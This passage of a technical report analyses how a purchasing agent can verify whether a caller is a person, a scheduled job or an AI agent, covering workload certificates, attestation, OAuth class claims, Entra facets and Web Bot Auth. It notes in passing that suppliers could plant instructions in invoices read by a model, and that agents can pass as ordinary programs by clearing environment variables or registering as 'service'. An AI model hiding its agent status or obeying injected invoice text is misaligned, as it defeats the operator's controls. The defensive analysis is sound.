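Many proxies deal with this by copying the caller's certificate details into a header. This is safe only if the proxy deletes any header of the same name that the caller sent, and the agent accepts connections only from the proxy. Otherwise, a caller can write the header itself and claim any SPIFFE ID.

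WIMSE's alternative is for the caller to sign something that travels with the request. It uses two tokens. The first, a Workload Identity Token, comes from the issuer and connects the caller's identifier to a public key. The caller creates the second, a Workload Proof Token, for a particular request and signs it with the matching private key. The verifier then checks that:

- the issuer's signature on the identity token is valid
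- the proof token's signature matches the public key in the identity token
- the proof token contains a hash of that identity token
- the proof token is addressed to this agent, has not expired and has a unique identifier that the verifier has not seen before

Both tokens can pass through a proxy unchanged, but none of the claims that Kasselman and colleagues name for the proof token covers the request body. A faulty or compromised proxy could therefore change invoice 4471 to 4417 and leave a valid proof attached. WIMSE's other method, based on HTTP Message Signatures, covers this case because the caller signs the method, the path and a digest of the body.

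Signed requests are not tied to the connection they arrive on, so someone who obtains one may be able to send it elsewhere. In an HTTP signature, the request target normally contains only the path and query. If the caller does not also sign the host name, an attacker could take a request meant for a test copy of the purchasing agent and relay it to the real one. The remedies are short lifetimes, single-use identifiers and signing the intended recipient.

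For a nightly job that connects directly to the agent, mutual TLS is simpler than signing requests and protects the whole exchange. If a proxy sits between them, a signed request lets the agent check the job's identity for itself, and signing the body lets it detect whether the proxy changed the invoice number. Operators can use both, with mutual TLS on each connection and an end-to-end signature.

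### Evidence from the hardware

SPIRE's node program relies on information from the operating system and Kubernetes to determine which process is requesting an identity. Anyone who controls the operating system can falsify that information. Remote attestation reduces this dependence by having a chip sign evidence about the software it is running.

The IETF's architecture for remote attestation has three roles. The attester is the machine or program that produces evidence about itself. The verifier appraises that evidence, using the chip maker's certificates and a list of expected values. The relying party receives the result and decides what to do. The component that assigns source classes for the purchasing agent is a relying party in this scheme, despite what the names might suggest. The verifier is often a separate service, which the company, its cloud provider or the chip maker may run.

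The evidence consists mainly of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of code. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most business computers, keeps a running record of what the machine loads at start-up. If *r* is the value in one of its registers and *c* is the next piece of code, the chip computes:

*r*new = H(*r* ‖ H(*c*))

Here H is a hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software cannot write a chosen value directly into the register, so the final value depends on every piece of code measured and the order in which it was measured. The chip signs the register's value together with a fresh random number from the verifier, so an old signature cannot be replayed.

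Some processors can also isolate a single program or virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including its operating system, and sign a report containing a measurement of its memory at launch. The program can include a hash of its public key in that report. Anyone who checks the report knows that the key belongs to a program that started from the measured code, and an issuer can give that key a certificate.

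A valid report proves that a genuine chip loaded code with a particular hash. The hash establishes the caller's class only if someone has read the code, decided that it is a scheduled payment program and added the hash to a list. Every software update changes the hash, so someone has to repeat the review or approve the new version without one. The hash also doesn't cover anything the program reads after it starts, such as settings or replies from other services.

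### An attester for each agent instance

Hardware evidence describes code on a machine, but an operator may want to know which AI product and model are calling. In *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, McGuinness (2026) proposes conveying this through OAuth, a family of standards in which an authorisation server issues access tokens. An agent platform usually registers with that server once and runs many agents under the same client identifier, so a service that receives their tokens cannot tell one agent session from another.

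In this proposal, an agent attester, typically the platform's own control software, signs evidence about each agent instance. Unlike the attester in remote attestation, it vouches for something other than itself. The evidence must include a unique identifier for the instance and may also name the platform and configured model and describe the runtime environment. The authorisation server checks the evidence and issues a token that contains the identifier and works only with the instance's key. The token also marks the caller as an `ai_agent`, which is one of several ways a login server can sign a caller's class.

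McGuinness distinguishes three levels of assurance. In platform self-attestation, the platform vouches for its own agents, so a service must not treat the named model as independently verified. Hardware-rooted attestation adds signed evidence about the runtime. In independent attestation, the attester is a separate party, such as a company vouching for the agents it runs on someone else's platform. If an agent's program runs on an attested machine but calls a model hosted elsewhere, the hardware measurement covers the program but not the model.

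The model claim can also become out of date. It names the main model configured when the attester signed the evidence, though the agent may send some operations to other models. If the platform changes the main model, the attester must issue new evidence before the agent can obtain more tokens, but the authorisation server cannot detect a failure to do so. Tokens already issued keep the old model's name until they expire. McGuinness notes that one of the two permitted forms of evidence can last for hours or days in some systems.

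The attester decides who gets the `ai_agent` mark, and the draft contains no test for telling an autonomous agent from a script. Services must not base security guarantees on this classification alone. A registered platform must supply evidence with nearly every token request, because otherwise an agent could omit it and look like an ordinary program. But platforms need not register, and even registered ones can have exemptions for requests from their control software. The mark is therefore some evidence that an agent is calling, but its absence is very weak evidence that one is not.

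Attestation is weaker still when the agent runs on someone's own computer. McGuinness says the platform then confirms only that it issued the session to a logged-in account and tied that session to a key. It does not confirm the state of the computer. Anyone who obtains the user's platform login may be able to create agent instances in that user's name.

In *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, Steele (2026) wanted AWS's activity logs to show whether an engineer or an AI agent on the engineer's laptop had made a change. Coding agents make this fairly easy because they set environment variables, which are named values that a program passes to the tools it starts. Claude Code, for instance, sets `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`. Steele's plan is for an identity provider to check for these variables and add the result to a signed token, on the reasoning that agents are generally not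 malicious and do not hide. This is a sensible basis for a log used to reconstruct accidents, but a poor one for deciding who may pay an invoice, because a program that clears the variable before making its request will look like the engineer.

### AWS's preview of workload identities

AWS began to offer SPIFFE identities as part of its platform in late 2026. Until then, its tokens for proving a program's identity to outside services were less specific. In AWS's example, the token's subject is `arn:aws:iam::ACCOUNT_ID:role/MyAppRole`, which identifies a role, so the nightly job and an internal agent would have the same subject if they used the same role. AWS explains that the tokens could also carry tags and the identifier of the virtual machine or function that made the request. A service could sometimes use these to tell the two apart, but not if both ran on the same virtual machine with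 the same role.

AWS presented AWS IAM for Agents at its re:Invent conference. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* describes it as giving every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. IAM (Identity and Access Management) is AWS's permissions system. According to Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents*, the preview gives separate identities to workloads that share a role. AWS assigns these identities using attestation information from the service that runs each workload. Customers can refer to them in access rules and see them in AWS's activity logs.

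*AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026), a Chinese-language news report that cites AWS's documentation, describes how AWS's token service compares the workload's actual environment with an identity template and then issues a credential. The preview covers Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and two parts of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running AI agents. A JWT lasts for up to one hour. An X.509 certificate, the type that TLS uses, lasts for 12 hours by default, so a thief who copied its private key could impersonate the workload for up to that long. Administrators can reduce the certificate's lifetime to one hour.

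AWS does the work of both SPIRE's server and its node program here, so the customer has much less software to run correctly. This doesn't establish whether the caller is an AI agent. Running on AgentCore suggests that a workload is one, but a developer could deploy an ordinary script there. The managed Kubernetes service runs programs of every kind, including AI agents, so an identity from it is little evidence of class until someone writes a template that separates agents from other programs. Before the preview, AWS already created identities automatically for agents hosted on AgentCore, while customers who ran agents elsewhere created them by hand, so the accuracy of those identities depended on whoever registered the agent.

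Relying on the platform to attest the caller's class also means depending on its security. SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access* reports a flaw in AgentCore, since fixed, that exposed agents' temporary credentials.

### What has to hold at each level

The verifier sees only a certificate or token and a signature. These establish the caller's class only if quite a few other people and systems have done their jobs.

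| Party or system | What must be true | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrators, and anyone else who can deploy programs | They run only the right kind of program under each service account | An AI agent deployed under the nightly job's account receives the job's certificate |
| Authors of registration entries and templates | The selectors match one kind of caller, and the path gives its class correctly | Every matching program receives the wrong class |
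| Node software, including the operating system, Kubernetes and SPIRE's node program | It reports each process's properties correctly and keeps the keys secret | An intruder on one machine can take any identity registered for that machine |
| Certificate authority | It signs only what the entries allow, and nobody else can use its key | An attacker can create a caller of any class in the trust domain |
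| Cloud provider | Its statements about machines and workloads are accurate | A false machine or workload can obtain a real identity |
| Chip maker, where the operator uses hardware evidence | Its chips measure code correctly and protect their signing keys | An attacker can forge a report for any code |
| Agent attester, where the operator relies on one | It identifies each instance properly and applies a sensible definition of "agent" | An agent can pass as an ordinary program, or many agents can share one identity |

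Hardware evidence mainly reduces dependence on the node software, but the operator has to trust the chip maker instead. It does not protect against a registration entry with the wrong class. For most companies, a wrong entry is probably more likely than a forged chip report, because one hurried administrator can create it, while forging a report takes a serious attack. The risk of wrong entries is also easy to reduce, for example by requiring a second person to approve any entry under `/scheduled/`.

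### The nightly job, with and without a language model

In case (b), the nightly job sends `pay invoice 4471, caller_type: human` because its developer copied the field from another request. Suppose the job has the certificate described earlier. The verifier completes the mutual TLS exchange, reads `/scheduled/nightly-payments` and assigns the class "scheduled program". It ignores the `caller_type` field, so the class is correct without the model having to detect the developer's mistake. The purchasing agent then applies the rule for nightly jobs and pays the invoice only if someone has already approved it.

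The certificate is less conclusive about whether a schedule started the caller. SPIRE matched a namespace and a service account, and neither contains the time of day or the reason the process started. An administrator can start the same Kubernetes job by hand with a single command, and it will receive the same certificate. So will a program that an engineer starts from a command line inside the job's container. The verifier has established only that the caller runs where the company runs its scheduled jobs. To verify that the schedule started the caller, the company would have to restrict who can start programs there, or have the scheduler itself issue a signed statement for each run.

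Now suppose the developer changes the job without telling anyone. When an invoice is hard to match to a purchase order, the job now sends its text to a language model and requests whichever payments the model recommends. The job still starts at night, in the same namespace and under the same account. SPIRE issues the same certificate, and the purchasing agent assigns the same class. But the decision now depends partly on a model that reads text from suppliers, and a supplier could put instructions to the model in an invoice.

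Whether the job has become an AI agent depends on the definition. Kasselman and colleagues define an agent as a workload that interacts iteratively with a model and tools, which might exclude a job that consults the model once per invoice. McGuinness refers to autonomous or semi-autonomous software, typically driven by a model, and leaves the attester to draw the boundary. The operator of the purchasing agent would do better to define the class by what matters for payments. For example, a program could count as an agent if a model's output can change which payments it requests. Under that definition, the job belongs in `/agents/` and its certificate is wrong.

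Including the hash of the job's program image in the registration entry could expose the change. The new version will not match, so the job will get no certificate until someone updates the entry. This forces a review, but the reviewer still has to find the call to the model in the code. A hardware measurement has the same effect and the same limit. Neither control would detect the change if the original program could already call a model and the developer only changed a setting stored outside the image.

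Network rules close part of that gap. The platform can block the job from contacting anything except the invoice database and the purchasing agent, and the issuer can require this restriction before granting a `/scheduled/` identity. The job then cannot reach a hosted model directly. It could still run a small model in its own image, or read a model's recommendations from the invoice database if another program writes them there.

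The company's payment rule gives some protection even if all of this fails. The hidden model can influence which approved invoices the job pays and when, but it cannot add a new one. A looser rule, such as letting scheduled jobs pay any invoice under $500, would have depended on their code being predictable, which the certificate never established.

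## Class as a claim signed by a login server

A workload certificate can identify the nightly job in case (b), but no platform can inspect the employee in case (a), a person using a chat app, the way SPIRE inspects a process. Most companies already run a login server, which OAuth calls an authorisation server. It checks employees' passwords and second factors, keeps a directory of accounts and issues tokens to software. Because it signs the tokens, it can also sign a statement of the caller's class. The purchasing agent's verifier then depends on the login server's records and on how classes are entered in them.

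In OAuth, the client is the software that asks for a token, the subject is the account or program the token is about, and the resource server is the service that accepts the token. Here the purchasing agent is the resource server and its callers are clients.

### How the login server issues a token

A grant, in OAuth, is a way of obtaining a token. For a person with a browser, the usual one is the authorisation code grant, with an extra protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). When the employee opens the chat app:

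1. The app generates a random secret *v* and sends her browser to the login server with the app's client identifier and a hash, *c* = H(*v*).
2. She logs in on the login server's own page, so the app never sees her password.
3. The login server sends her browser back to the app with a short-lived code that works once.
4. The app sends the code and *v* to the login server, which issues a token only if H(*v*) = *c*. Someone who intercepted the code alone cannot use it.
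5. The login server writes her account identifier (`sub`), the app's identifier (`client_id`), the intended recipient (`aud`) and an expiry time into the token, and signs it.
6. The app sends the token with her request, and the purchasing agent's verifier checks the signature, issuer, recipient and expiry time.

A machine without a browser can use the device code grant. The machine displays a short code, the user enters it and logs in on her phone, and the machine polls the login server until a token is ready. No user takes part in the client credentials grant. A program sends its own identifier with a secret or a signed statement, and the token's subject is the program.

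The grant is therefore a hint about class, since the first two need somebody to log in and the third does not. But it describes how the client obtained the token, possibly long before the request. Login servers also issue refresh tokens, which let a client obtain new access tokens without another login. For example, the nightly job's developer might log in once with a device code and save the refresh token in the job's settings. Weeks later, the job still gets a valid token every night with the developer as its subject, although no person has been involved since that login.

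Client credentials are better evidence that no user logged in, but an autonomous AI agent can use this grant just as a nightly job can. The verifier also may not know which grant the client used. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that `sub` routinely holds users, service accounts, AI agents and workloads, with no standard way to tell them apart. A verifier can guess that the caller is a program when `sub` matches `client_id`. This guess is unsafe if clients can choose their own identifiers, because a program could register one that matches an employee's account.

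### A gateway with two personas

*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a production system that sorts callers partly by grant. Teams had built dozens of MCP servers, some with no authentication and others with a single key that all callers shared. A gateway now checks each caller against the company's login server and forwards the request with whatever credential the MCP server needs. An operator could put the purchasing agent behind such a gateway as another MCP server.

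The gateway recognises two personas. A user is a person driving an AI client, and a non-user is a batch job, a scheduled pipeline or an agent with no human in the loop. Kumar and colleagues use the example of an Office 365 server to explain why both are needed. When an employee asks an assistant to summarise her unread mail, the call must run as her and reach only her mailbox. A nightly program that compiles a team calendar must not be able to act as any individual. Both callers use the same address, and the token each presents determines its persona.

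The persona then limits which of seven mechanisms the gateway and server can use:

| Mechanism | User | Non-user |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | Yes | Yes |
| Static API key, a long-lived secret | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic API key, made for one account | Yes | Yes |
| Authorisation code with PKCE, one shared client registration | Yes | No |
| Authorisation code with PKCE, a registration per customer or integration | Yes | No |
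| Client credentials | No | Yes |
| Platform app-context, an identity the company's own platform gives a program | No | Yes |

Both personas can use the first three mechanisms, so a server that sees only one of them can't tell the caller's class from it. A dynamic key could still help because it belongs to a particular account, but the evidence would then be the account's record, which has to show whether a person or a program owns the account.

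Kumar and colleagues call the division between personas a security boundary because a program with no user cannot complete an interactive login and so cannot obtain a user's token. The boundary is weaker after login. The gateway keeps the employee's token, refreshes it silently when it expires, and gives her client only a session handle, an opaque string to present with each call. Unless the gateway ties the handle to a key, it will treat a script that copies the handle as a user until the session ends.

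The personas also don't match the source classes. Under the user persona, the direct caller may be a chat app that passes on what the employee typed or an AI assistant that composed the request itself. The non-user persona groups the nightly job with autonomous agents, although the purchasing agent needs to distinguish them. The type of client software doesn't always help either, because people at this company use agent frameworks and low-code tools under both personas, for interactive sessions and for unattended jobs.

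In one of the gateway's flows, the server may not receive the persona. Some tools run under a service account even when an employee starts them. The gateway identifies the employee, checks that she may use that account, and forwards the call with the account's credential. The gateway's log records both identities, but a server that checks only the credential identifies the caller as the service account. The paper describes running the system but does not measure how often the gateway assigns the wrong persona.

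### The password grant

For service accounts, the gateway uses the Resource Owner Password Credentials grant (password grant). The program sends a username and password to the login server and receives a token. Kumar and colleagues use this grant only for machine identities.

RFC 9700, the IETF's current security guidance for OAuth, says that nobody should use the password grant. The grant exposes a user's password to the client, so the password can leak from more places, and it works poorly with second factors. These objections are weaker for a service account, since the program must hold some secret anyway and can't confirm a login on a phone. But the client credentials grant does the same job within the guidance, and the gateway already uses it to reach some of its servers. The paper gives no reason for preferring the password grant for callers logging in to the gateway.

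The choice also makes the caller's class harder to determine. OAuth's password grant was designed for users' accounts. *OAuth 2.0 Entity Profiles* (Mora, Dingle and McGuinness, 2026), a draft standard for stating class in tokens, labels the grant "legacy" and gives its subject as a user. The gateway treats a token obtained this way as a machine's, which is correct as long as the company enforces its own restriction. A verifier that applied the draft's table to the same token would class the nightly job as a person.

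### Claims that name the class

Mora and colleagues propose that the login server write the caller's class into the token, so that verifiers don't have to infer it from the grant. Two of the three authors work at Microsoft. Their April 2026 draft is a proposal by individuals, not a finished standard, and was due to expire on 17 October unless renewed.

The draft defines two claims. `client_profile` describes the software that requested the token, and `sub_profile` describes the subject. It also defines seven values:

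| Value | What it describes | In `client_profile` | In `sub_profile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `user` | A human who interacts through a client | No | Yes |
| `device` | Hardware such as a smart TV, sensor or kiosk | Yes | Yes |
| `native_app` | An application installed on a device | Yes | No |
| `web_app` | An application that runs on a web server | Yes | No |
| `browser_app` | An application that runs inside the browser | Yes | No |
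| `service` | A backend program without direct user interaction | Yes | Yes |
| `ai_agent` | An autonomous or semi-autonomous system that can start actions and make decisions | Yes | Yes |

Separate claims for the software and the account are better than a single claim because the two can belong to different classes. If an AI assistant calls with an employee's authority, the token can contain `sub_profile: user` and `client_profile: ai_agent`. A verifier that read only `sub_profile` would class the assistant as a person. Mora and colleagues warn that this can produce a confused deputy when a token also has an `act` claim, which names a party acting for the subject.

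None of the seven values means "scheduled program". The nightly job would get `service`, like every other backend program in the company. The draft lets organisations define private values, so the login server could issue something like `corp.example.scheduled_job`, provided the purchasing agent's verifier is configured to recognise it.

A claim can hold several values separated by spaces, as in `service ai_agent`. No value implies or outranks another, and if the rules for two values conflict, the service should apply the more restrictive result. The draft discourages contradictory pairs but lists `user ai_agent` as acceptable for an AI agent that works as a "digital employee". A verifier should therefore check for `ai_agent` before treating a caller whose claim contains `user` as a person.

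### Values that come from registration

The login server can take `sub_profile` from the account's record, from attributes returned at login, from the grant or from a mapping that an administrator set up. The draft forbids the server from using the client's declared profile or request parameters to set it directly. However, the client chooses the grant by naming it in its request, so a server that uses the grant as evidence also has to limit which grants each client may use.

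`client_profile` has a weaker origin because the software being classified can supply the value itself. In OAuth's dynamic registration protocol, software sends the login server a description of itself and receives a client identifier. Under the draft, that description can include a `client_profile`. A developer could register an AI agent as `service`, and the login server could copy that value into every token it issues to the agent.

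If nobody checks the value a client registers, the signed claim is still a self-declared label, like an AWS request tag that a template copies into a SPIFFE ID. A registered value is somewhat better than the `caller_type` field because the caller can't pick a new one for each message, and the login server can stop clients from changing it later.

Mora and colleagues require the login server to verify a declared `client_profile`, and say that assignments should not rest solely on unverified self-assertion, but they leave the method of verification out of scope. Their suggestions include checking a registry, asking an administrator to approve the client and obtaining a statement from an accountable party. They also accept that it can be hard to verify objectively that something is an AI agent. A login server whose staff review every client would put the same string in the token as one that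 only checks that the declared value is spelled correctly, so the verifier's operator has to find out which kind of server it is relying on.

The draft argues that clients have an incentive to be accurate, since a false profile may lead to stricter treatment or rejection. But a false profile can also benefit a client of the purchasing agent, because an AI agent that registers as `service` might receive the treatment meant for a scheduled job. The draft's security advice calls `ai_agent` a privileged type and recommends extra checks before a client can have it. For the purchasing agent, a missing `ai_agent` label is more worrying than a false one, and it is harder to show that a `service` contains no agent than to confirm that a declared agent is one. In one of the draft's examples, a client registers as `service ai_agent` and the login server, applying its policy, records only `service`.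 That client's token would give a verifier no sign of the agent.

The Actor Profile draft uses the same values for parties that act on someone else's behalf. In it, McGuinness writes that `sub_profile` is only as trustworthy as the token's issuer. The draft says services must not accept `sub_profile` from issuers they don't trust, and their operators should list the types they accept from each trust domain. A working text from March 2026 adds that a login server which forwards a chain of actor claims without checking it "launders unverified actor claims" under its own signature. The same reasoning applies to a value copied from a registration form.

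Even a carefully checked `client_profile` describes only a registration. Many agents may share that registration unless an agent attester also gives the login server evidence about each instance.

### Auth0's version of the claims

Auth0, a commercial login service, already issues both claims in an Early Access feature. An administrator registers an AI agent and can link it to one or more OAuth clients. Auth0's *Agent Identity in Tokens* describes the resulting tokens. If the agent uses client credentials, it is the subject, and the token has `sub_profile: ai_agent` and `client_profile: service ai_agent`. If a person logs in through the agent's client, the token has `sub_profile: user` and `client_profile: ai_agent`, and an `act` claim names the agent.

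The second pattern also applies to the device, password and refresh-token grants. When a linked agent refreshes a token at three in the morning, the token's subject is still a user, but the client claim shows that an agent obtained it. This handles the saved-login problem for linked agents.

According to Auth0's *Agents as Principal*, linking is optional and reversible, and existing clients don't change until someone links them. The label therefore records an administrator's decision, and an unlinked agent's tokens do not identify it as an agent. The service that receives the tokens must also opt in through the `agent_subject_claims` setting, so a missing claim may only mean that the purchasing agent's operator forgot to turn that setting on. Mora and colleagues recommend a cautious default when a login server advertises these claims but a token lacks them.

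Auth0's documentation also departs from the Entity Profiles draft in small ways. It lists `client_profile` among the contents of `act`, which the draft forbids. One sample token classifies an actor as `browser_app`, which the draft allows only for clients. A verifier that follows the draft may reject `client_profile` inside `act` and should treat `browser_app` as unrecognised for an actor, so the operator should test the verifier on tokens from the login server it uses.

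### Two Entra tokens for the same agent

Microsoft Entra, the login service that many companies use with Microsoft 365, has its own claims for AI agents. An agent registered there has an agent identity, which it can use to obtain tokens in its own name. An organisation can also give the agent a user account.

Microsoft says these accounts work much like an employee's. With the right licences, an account has a mailbox and file storage. It appears in the organisation chart, and colleagues can mention it in Teams. It can't log in independently. It can't have a password, a passkey or a second factor, and it is exempt from multi-factor requirements. In Microsoft's description of the token request, the agent sends two credentials of its own and the account's username, using a grant type named `user_fic`, and no person takes part.

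Entra's documentation gives a complete sample token for an agent acting alone and a list of claims for an agent using its user account. Side by side, the main claims are:

| Claim | What it describes | Agent acting alone | Agent using its user account |
|---|---|---|---|
| `idtyp` | Type of subject | `app` | `user` |
| `oid` | The subject's directory entry | The agent identity | The agent's user account |
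| `azp` or `appid` | The client | The agent identity | The agent identity |
| `xms_idrel` | The subject's relationship to the organisation | Includes 7, a program's account | 1, a member user, or another user value |
| `xms_sub_fct` | Facts about the subject | Includes 11, agent identity | Includes 13, agent's user account |
| `xms_act_fct` | Facts about the client | Includes 11, agent identity | Includes 11, agent identity |

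The same agent can produce both tokens. A verifier that treats every caller whose `idtyp` is `user` as a person would classify the agent correctly from the first token but mistake it for a person from the second. Checking `xms_idrel` as well would not help, because it also describes the account as a user's.

The `idtyp` claim still distinguishes app accounts from user accounts, but an account of type `user` no longer has to belong to a human. This is easy to miss because Microsoft's *Optional claims reference* has called `idtyp` "the most accurate way" for an API to tell an app token from one that also involves a user.

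The last two rows, which Microsoft calls facet claims, give the verifier what it needs. In a third scenario, where an agent acts for a human user, `idtyp` is `user`, `oid` is the human's account and `xms_act_fct` includes 11. A verifier could therefore apply these rules in order and stop at the first match:

1. If `xms_sub_fct` includes 13, an agent's user account is the subject.
2. If `xms_sub_fct` includes 11, an agent identity is the subject.
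3. If `xms_act_fct` includes 11, an agent is acting for another account.
4. If `idtyp` is `app`, some other program is calling.
5. If `idtyp` is `user`, the subject is a user account and Entra has not marked the client as an agent.

The fifth result doesn't prove that a person is calling, since any unregistered script with an employee's token would produce it. Microsoft says verifiers should assume no order in the lists and ignore irrelevant values. Its sample token has `3 9 11` in one facet claim and `9 3 11` in the other. The sample also has an `xms_idrel` of `7 10`, although Microsoft says valid values are always odd, so a verifier that rejected every token with an unexpected number would reject this sample.

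Microsoft's pages support using the facets in authorisation decisions. In its overview of agent tokens, Microsoft tells services to extract claims for authorisation and to check the facets to identify what is calling. It also provides a library function that tests whether a token belongs to an agent's user account. The claims page advises against authorising on `xms_par_app_azp`, which identifies an agent's parent application, because many agents would gain access at once. It has no such warning about the facets.

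In another Microsoft guide, an example API validates `xms_par_app_azp` as the marker of an agent identity, which seems to conflict with that advice. The two are compatible if the API uses the claim only to recognise an agent and decides separately what that agent may do. The purchasing agent would use the facets the same way, mainly to keep agents out of the "person" class.

This depends on someone registering the agent as an agent. If a developer registers a model-driven program as an ordinary application, rule 4 will match it. Microsoft describes the facet claims as optional, so an operator should confirm that its tokens contain them before treating a missing 11 or 13 as evidence.

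### The employee and the nightly job

In case (a), the chat app obtains a token through the authorisation code grant and sends it with "pay invoice 4471". The token has the employee as its subject, `sub_profile: user` and `client_profile: web_app`. The verifier assigns the class "person", so the purchasing agent can ask her about the supplier's new bank details. This is correct if:

- the login server's records are accurate, and nobody else can use its signing key
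- the account belongs to a human, and no script or agent uses it
- whoever registered the chat app described it correctly, and the app forwards only what people type
- the caller is the client that obtained the token, which the verifier can check more reliably with proof of possession than with a bearer token

The third condition can fail without any attack. If the chat app lets employees schedule messages, a request may arrive when nobody is there to answer a question. The app must also present the employee's own token, because if its server calls the purchasing agent with the app's client credentials, every employee will look like a service. As in case (d), software may be operating the employee's browser, so the token is stronger evidence of whose account is in use than of whether the employee is present.

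In case (b), the job uses client credentials to get a token with `sub_profile: service`, or in Entra, a token with `idtyp: app` and no agent facet. As with the workload certificate, the verifier can ignore the `caller_type` field, but it must still tell this job apart from other services to apply the rule for nightly jobs. The operator can list the job's client identifier as a scheduled program, or have the login server issue a private value. Either works only if no other program can use the job's client secret. If the login server accepts SPIFFE certificates, the job could authenticate with its own and avoid a stored secret.

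If the developer later adds a call to a language model, the job's tokens will still have `service` in both claims until someone reviews the registration, just as its SPIFFE ID would stay the same until someone reviewed the SPIRE entry.

The more dangerous error is classifying a job as a person. This happens if the job runs on the developer's saved refresh token, or if it uses the password grant and the login server labels every such subject as a user. The purchasing agent might then ask about the changed bank details and mistake the job's next automated message for a person's answer. The operator can prevent this by restricting unattended clients to the client credentials grant, and by marking service accounts in the directory so that the login server takes `sub_profile` from the account's record.

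## Class of callers from outside the organisation

In case (c), another company's agent sends "pay invoice 4471" to the purchasing agent over A2A. The purchasing agent's company did not start that agent, so it has no entry in SPIRE and no account on the company's login server. The other company may well have its own login server, but the verifier can't use a token from that server until someone at the purchasing agent's company decides to trust the server's key and finds out how the server assigns classes.

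A purchasing company and a regular supplier can arrange this by hand. The purchasing company can register the supplier's system as a client of its own login server, or each company can agree to accept the other's workload certificates. The caller's class then comes from a record made when the companies began doing business. This is a lot of work with hundreds of suppliers, and each supplier has to manage a separate credential for every customer. It also doesn't cover a company making contact for the first time.

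### User-Agent strings and IP addresses

Websites have long received requests from unknown programs. They mostly sort these requests by the User-Agent header, in which the client software identifies itself, and by the IP address the request comes from.

The User-Agent is a self-declared label, like `caller_type`. Even honest agents have reasons to write something misleading in it. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, give the example of an agent built on the Chromium browser. The agent may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, even though it also wants the site to recognise it as an agent.

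An IP address is harder to fake than a self-declared label because the reply goes back to that address. An agent's operator can publish a list of its addresses, and the verifier can check each request against the list. But many agents run on rented cloud machines, where the platform owns the addresses and little connects them to the customer using them. Dedicated addresses are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous user.

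*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that only seven publish stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that others can use to check their requests. Six use User-Agents like Chrome's and connect from home or local IP addresses, so their requests resemble a person's.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent web agents to test sites they had built and recorded where the requests came from. The cloud version of one agent, BrowserUse, sent requests from 35 networks, and a commercial reputation service labelled only 2% of its IP addresses as data-centre addresses. Agents running on a user's own computer had the user's IP address. A classifier using only IP features identified the visitor as a particular tool or a human with 59.6% accuracy.

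Adding details of the encrypted connection and the browser raised accuracy to 99.3%, though the human visits all came from the researchers' own machines. Most of the browser details come from code that the page runs in the visitor's browser, so the purchasing agent can't collect them from a program that calls it over A2A.

### The site test behind the 80% figure

A widely repeated statistic suggests that most websites do not check who is behind an agent's name. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* reports that roughly 80% of sites tested let through agents with spoofed identities. The figure comes from DataDome, which sells bot protection, and appeared in a March 2026 retail report that it produced with Retail Economics, AWS and Botify.

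DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* describes a test in which the company sent requests to 698,214 reachable sites with a User-Agent string naming ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for people using ChatGPT. OpenAI publishes that program's IP addresses, so the sites could have detected the impersonation. Of the sites, 79.7% neither blocked nor challenged the request, and 17.8% stopped it. The trade news site PPC Land reports that 79.2% returned the HTTP status code for a normal page and 17.2% returned the code for a refusal.

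Neither account mentions a control, such as the same request with an ordinary browser's User-Agent. A public home page that admits everybody would therefore count as unprotected, even though the impostor got nothing that other visitors don't get. A site that blocks every request labelled ChatGPT, genuine or not, would count as protected. The test shows that about 80% of sites admit requests with an unverified ChatGPT-User string, but not how many give a caller extra access because of it, which is the mistake that could cost the purchasing agent's company money.

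DataDome also reports a separate 80% figure, for agents that do not identify themselves properly. It does not say how many agents it counted, but a similar share of the 30 agents in the survey, 23, did not publish a stable user-agent string and IP address range.

DataDome's traffic counts are better evidence that impersonation happens. *The AI Traffic Report*, which covers early 2026, counts 16.4 million requests that falsely claimed to come from Meta's data-collection agent and 7.9 million that falsely claimed to be ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot was impersonated at the highest rate, with nearly 2.4% of the requests using its name being false. Most requests under these names were therefore genuine by DataDome's checks, but a verifier that relies on the declared name will also accept the false ones.

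### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth replaces the unsupported claim in the User-Agent header with a signature that any site can check, even if it has never dealt with the caller before. Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) wrote the IETF working group's draft of 1 September 2026, which may still change. They had bots visiting websites in mind, so the caller signs its requests and the website verifies them. Here, the purchasing agent verifies the requests instead of a website.

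A signed request has three additional headers:

| Header | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The web address where the caller publishes its public keys |
| `Signature-Input` | A list of the signed parts, the times of creation and expiry, a hash that identifies the key, and the tag `web-bot-auth` |
| `Signature` | The signature |

Suppose the supplier in case (c) owns the domain `supplier.example`. The exchange then goes as follows:

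1. The supplier generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory, a file at a fixed path on its domain.
2. Its agent writes the request, signs it with the private key and adds the three headers.
3. The purchasing agent's verifier reads `Signature-Agent` and checks whether it already holds that key from that address. If not, it fetches the directory over HTTPS and does not follow redirects.
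4. The verifier picks the key that matches the hash in `Signature-Input`, checks the signature against the request it received, and checks that the signature has not expired.
5. If everything matches, the verifier uses the directory's address as the caller's identifier.

Because the identifier is an address, verifiers will still recognise the supplier after it replaces its keys, which is one of the draft's main aims. This continuity helps a caller keep a good reputation, but a caller with a bad one can abandon its address and set up another, so lists of trusted addresses are more useful than lists of banned ones.

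Until step 3 succeeds, the value in `Signature-Agent` is only a claim, because any caller can write `supplier.example` there. The draft forbids verifiers from applying any policy to the address before connecting it to the signing key. If the directory is unreachable, the result is "unverified", which the draft keeps separate from "invalid" because an outage is not evidence of forgery.

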